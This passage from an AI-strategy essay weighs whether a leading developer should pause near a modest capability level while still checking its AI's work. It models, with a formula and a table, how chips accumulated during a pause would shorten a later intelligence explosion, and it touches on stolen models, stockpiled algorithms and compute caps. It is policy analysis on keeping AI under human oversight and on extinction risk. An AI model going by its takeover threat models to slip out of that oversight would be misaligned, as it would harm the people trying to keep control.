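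These replies weaken the case for ending supervision early much more than the case for stopping at a modest level of capability, and they don't give a leader a reason to keep scaling. A leader that stops near Min-H and keeps checking its AI's work can still hand over later if the rival gets close, but one that hands over at once can't go back to checking.

### Chips that pile up during the pause

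The world keeps making AI chips while the leader holds capability steady, so progress may be faster when it resumes. Forethought raises this objection to the long slowdown in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s.

With the AI Futures Project's estimate of a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute, the effect of a pause is

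Speed-up after the pause = 5^(0.7 × *T* ÷ 12)

where *T* is the length of the pause in months, and 0.7 is the number of tenfold increases in compute each year. The last column of the table shows what happens to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year if nobody had paused.

| Pause (months) | Growth in compute | Speed-up | Length of the intelligence explosion (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
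| 3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 9.1 |
| 6 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | 6.8 |
| 9 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5 times | 3.1 times | 3.9 |

For a three-month pause, this drawback is modest, especially compared with a theft that removes six months of margin. For a nine-month pause it is considerable, since people would have less than half as long to notice and correct mistakes during the most dangerous period. The speed-up would still be far below the 25-fold one that Forethought calculates for a three-year slowdown. The drawback would be smaller if chip production grew more slowly than in the scenario, or if progress depended less on compute.

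How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous the original path was. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But in a world where the risk of extinction was only 10%, a shortage of chips might have prevented such an explosion altogether, so piling up chips could create a new danger. A few months of growth could trigger an explosion only if the world already had almost enough compute for one.

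Unused software can pile up too. In the *AI 2040* agreement, companies publish new algorithms, including some that are too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the agreement could use them all at once. A leader that pauses alone avoids this by stopping all capability research. If it continues that research on a small scale, it will end the pause with a stock of untested improvements, which a rival could steal along with the model.

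The objection applies more strongly to a leader that matches a dependent rival's pace. In the earlier example, matching delays Min-H by almost a year, by which time the world has about five times as much compute. The two months of work between Min-H and the next dangerous level might then take less than three weeks. The leader could go more slowly, but only if its rivals did the same.

Kokotajlo suggests that it could help to require companies to use, for instance, 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. A company that had been putting all its chips into research would then need a year of fivefold growth to regain its original research compute. But a company or government that abandoned the limit could quickly switch the other chips back to research.
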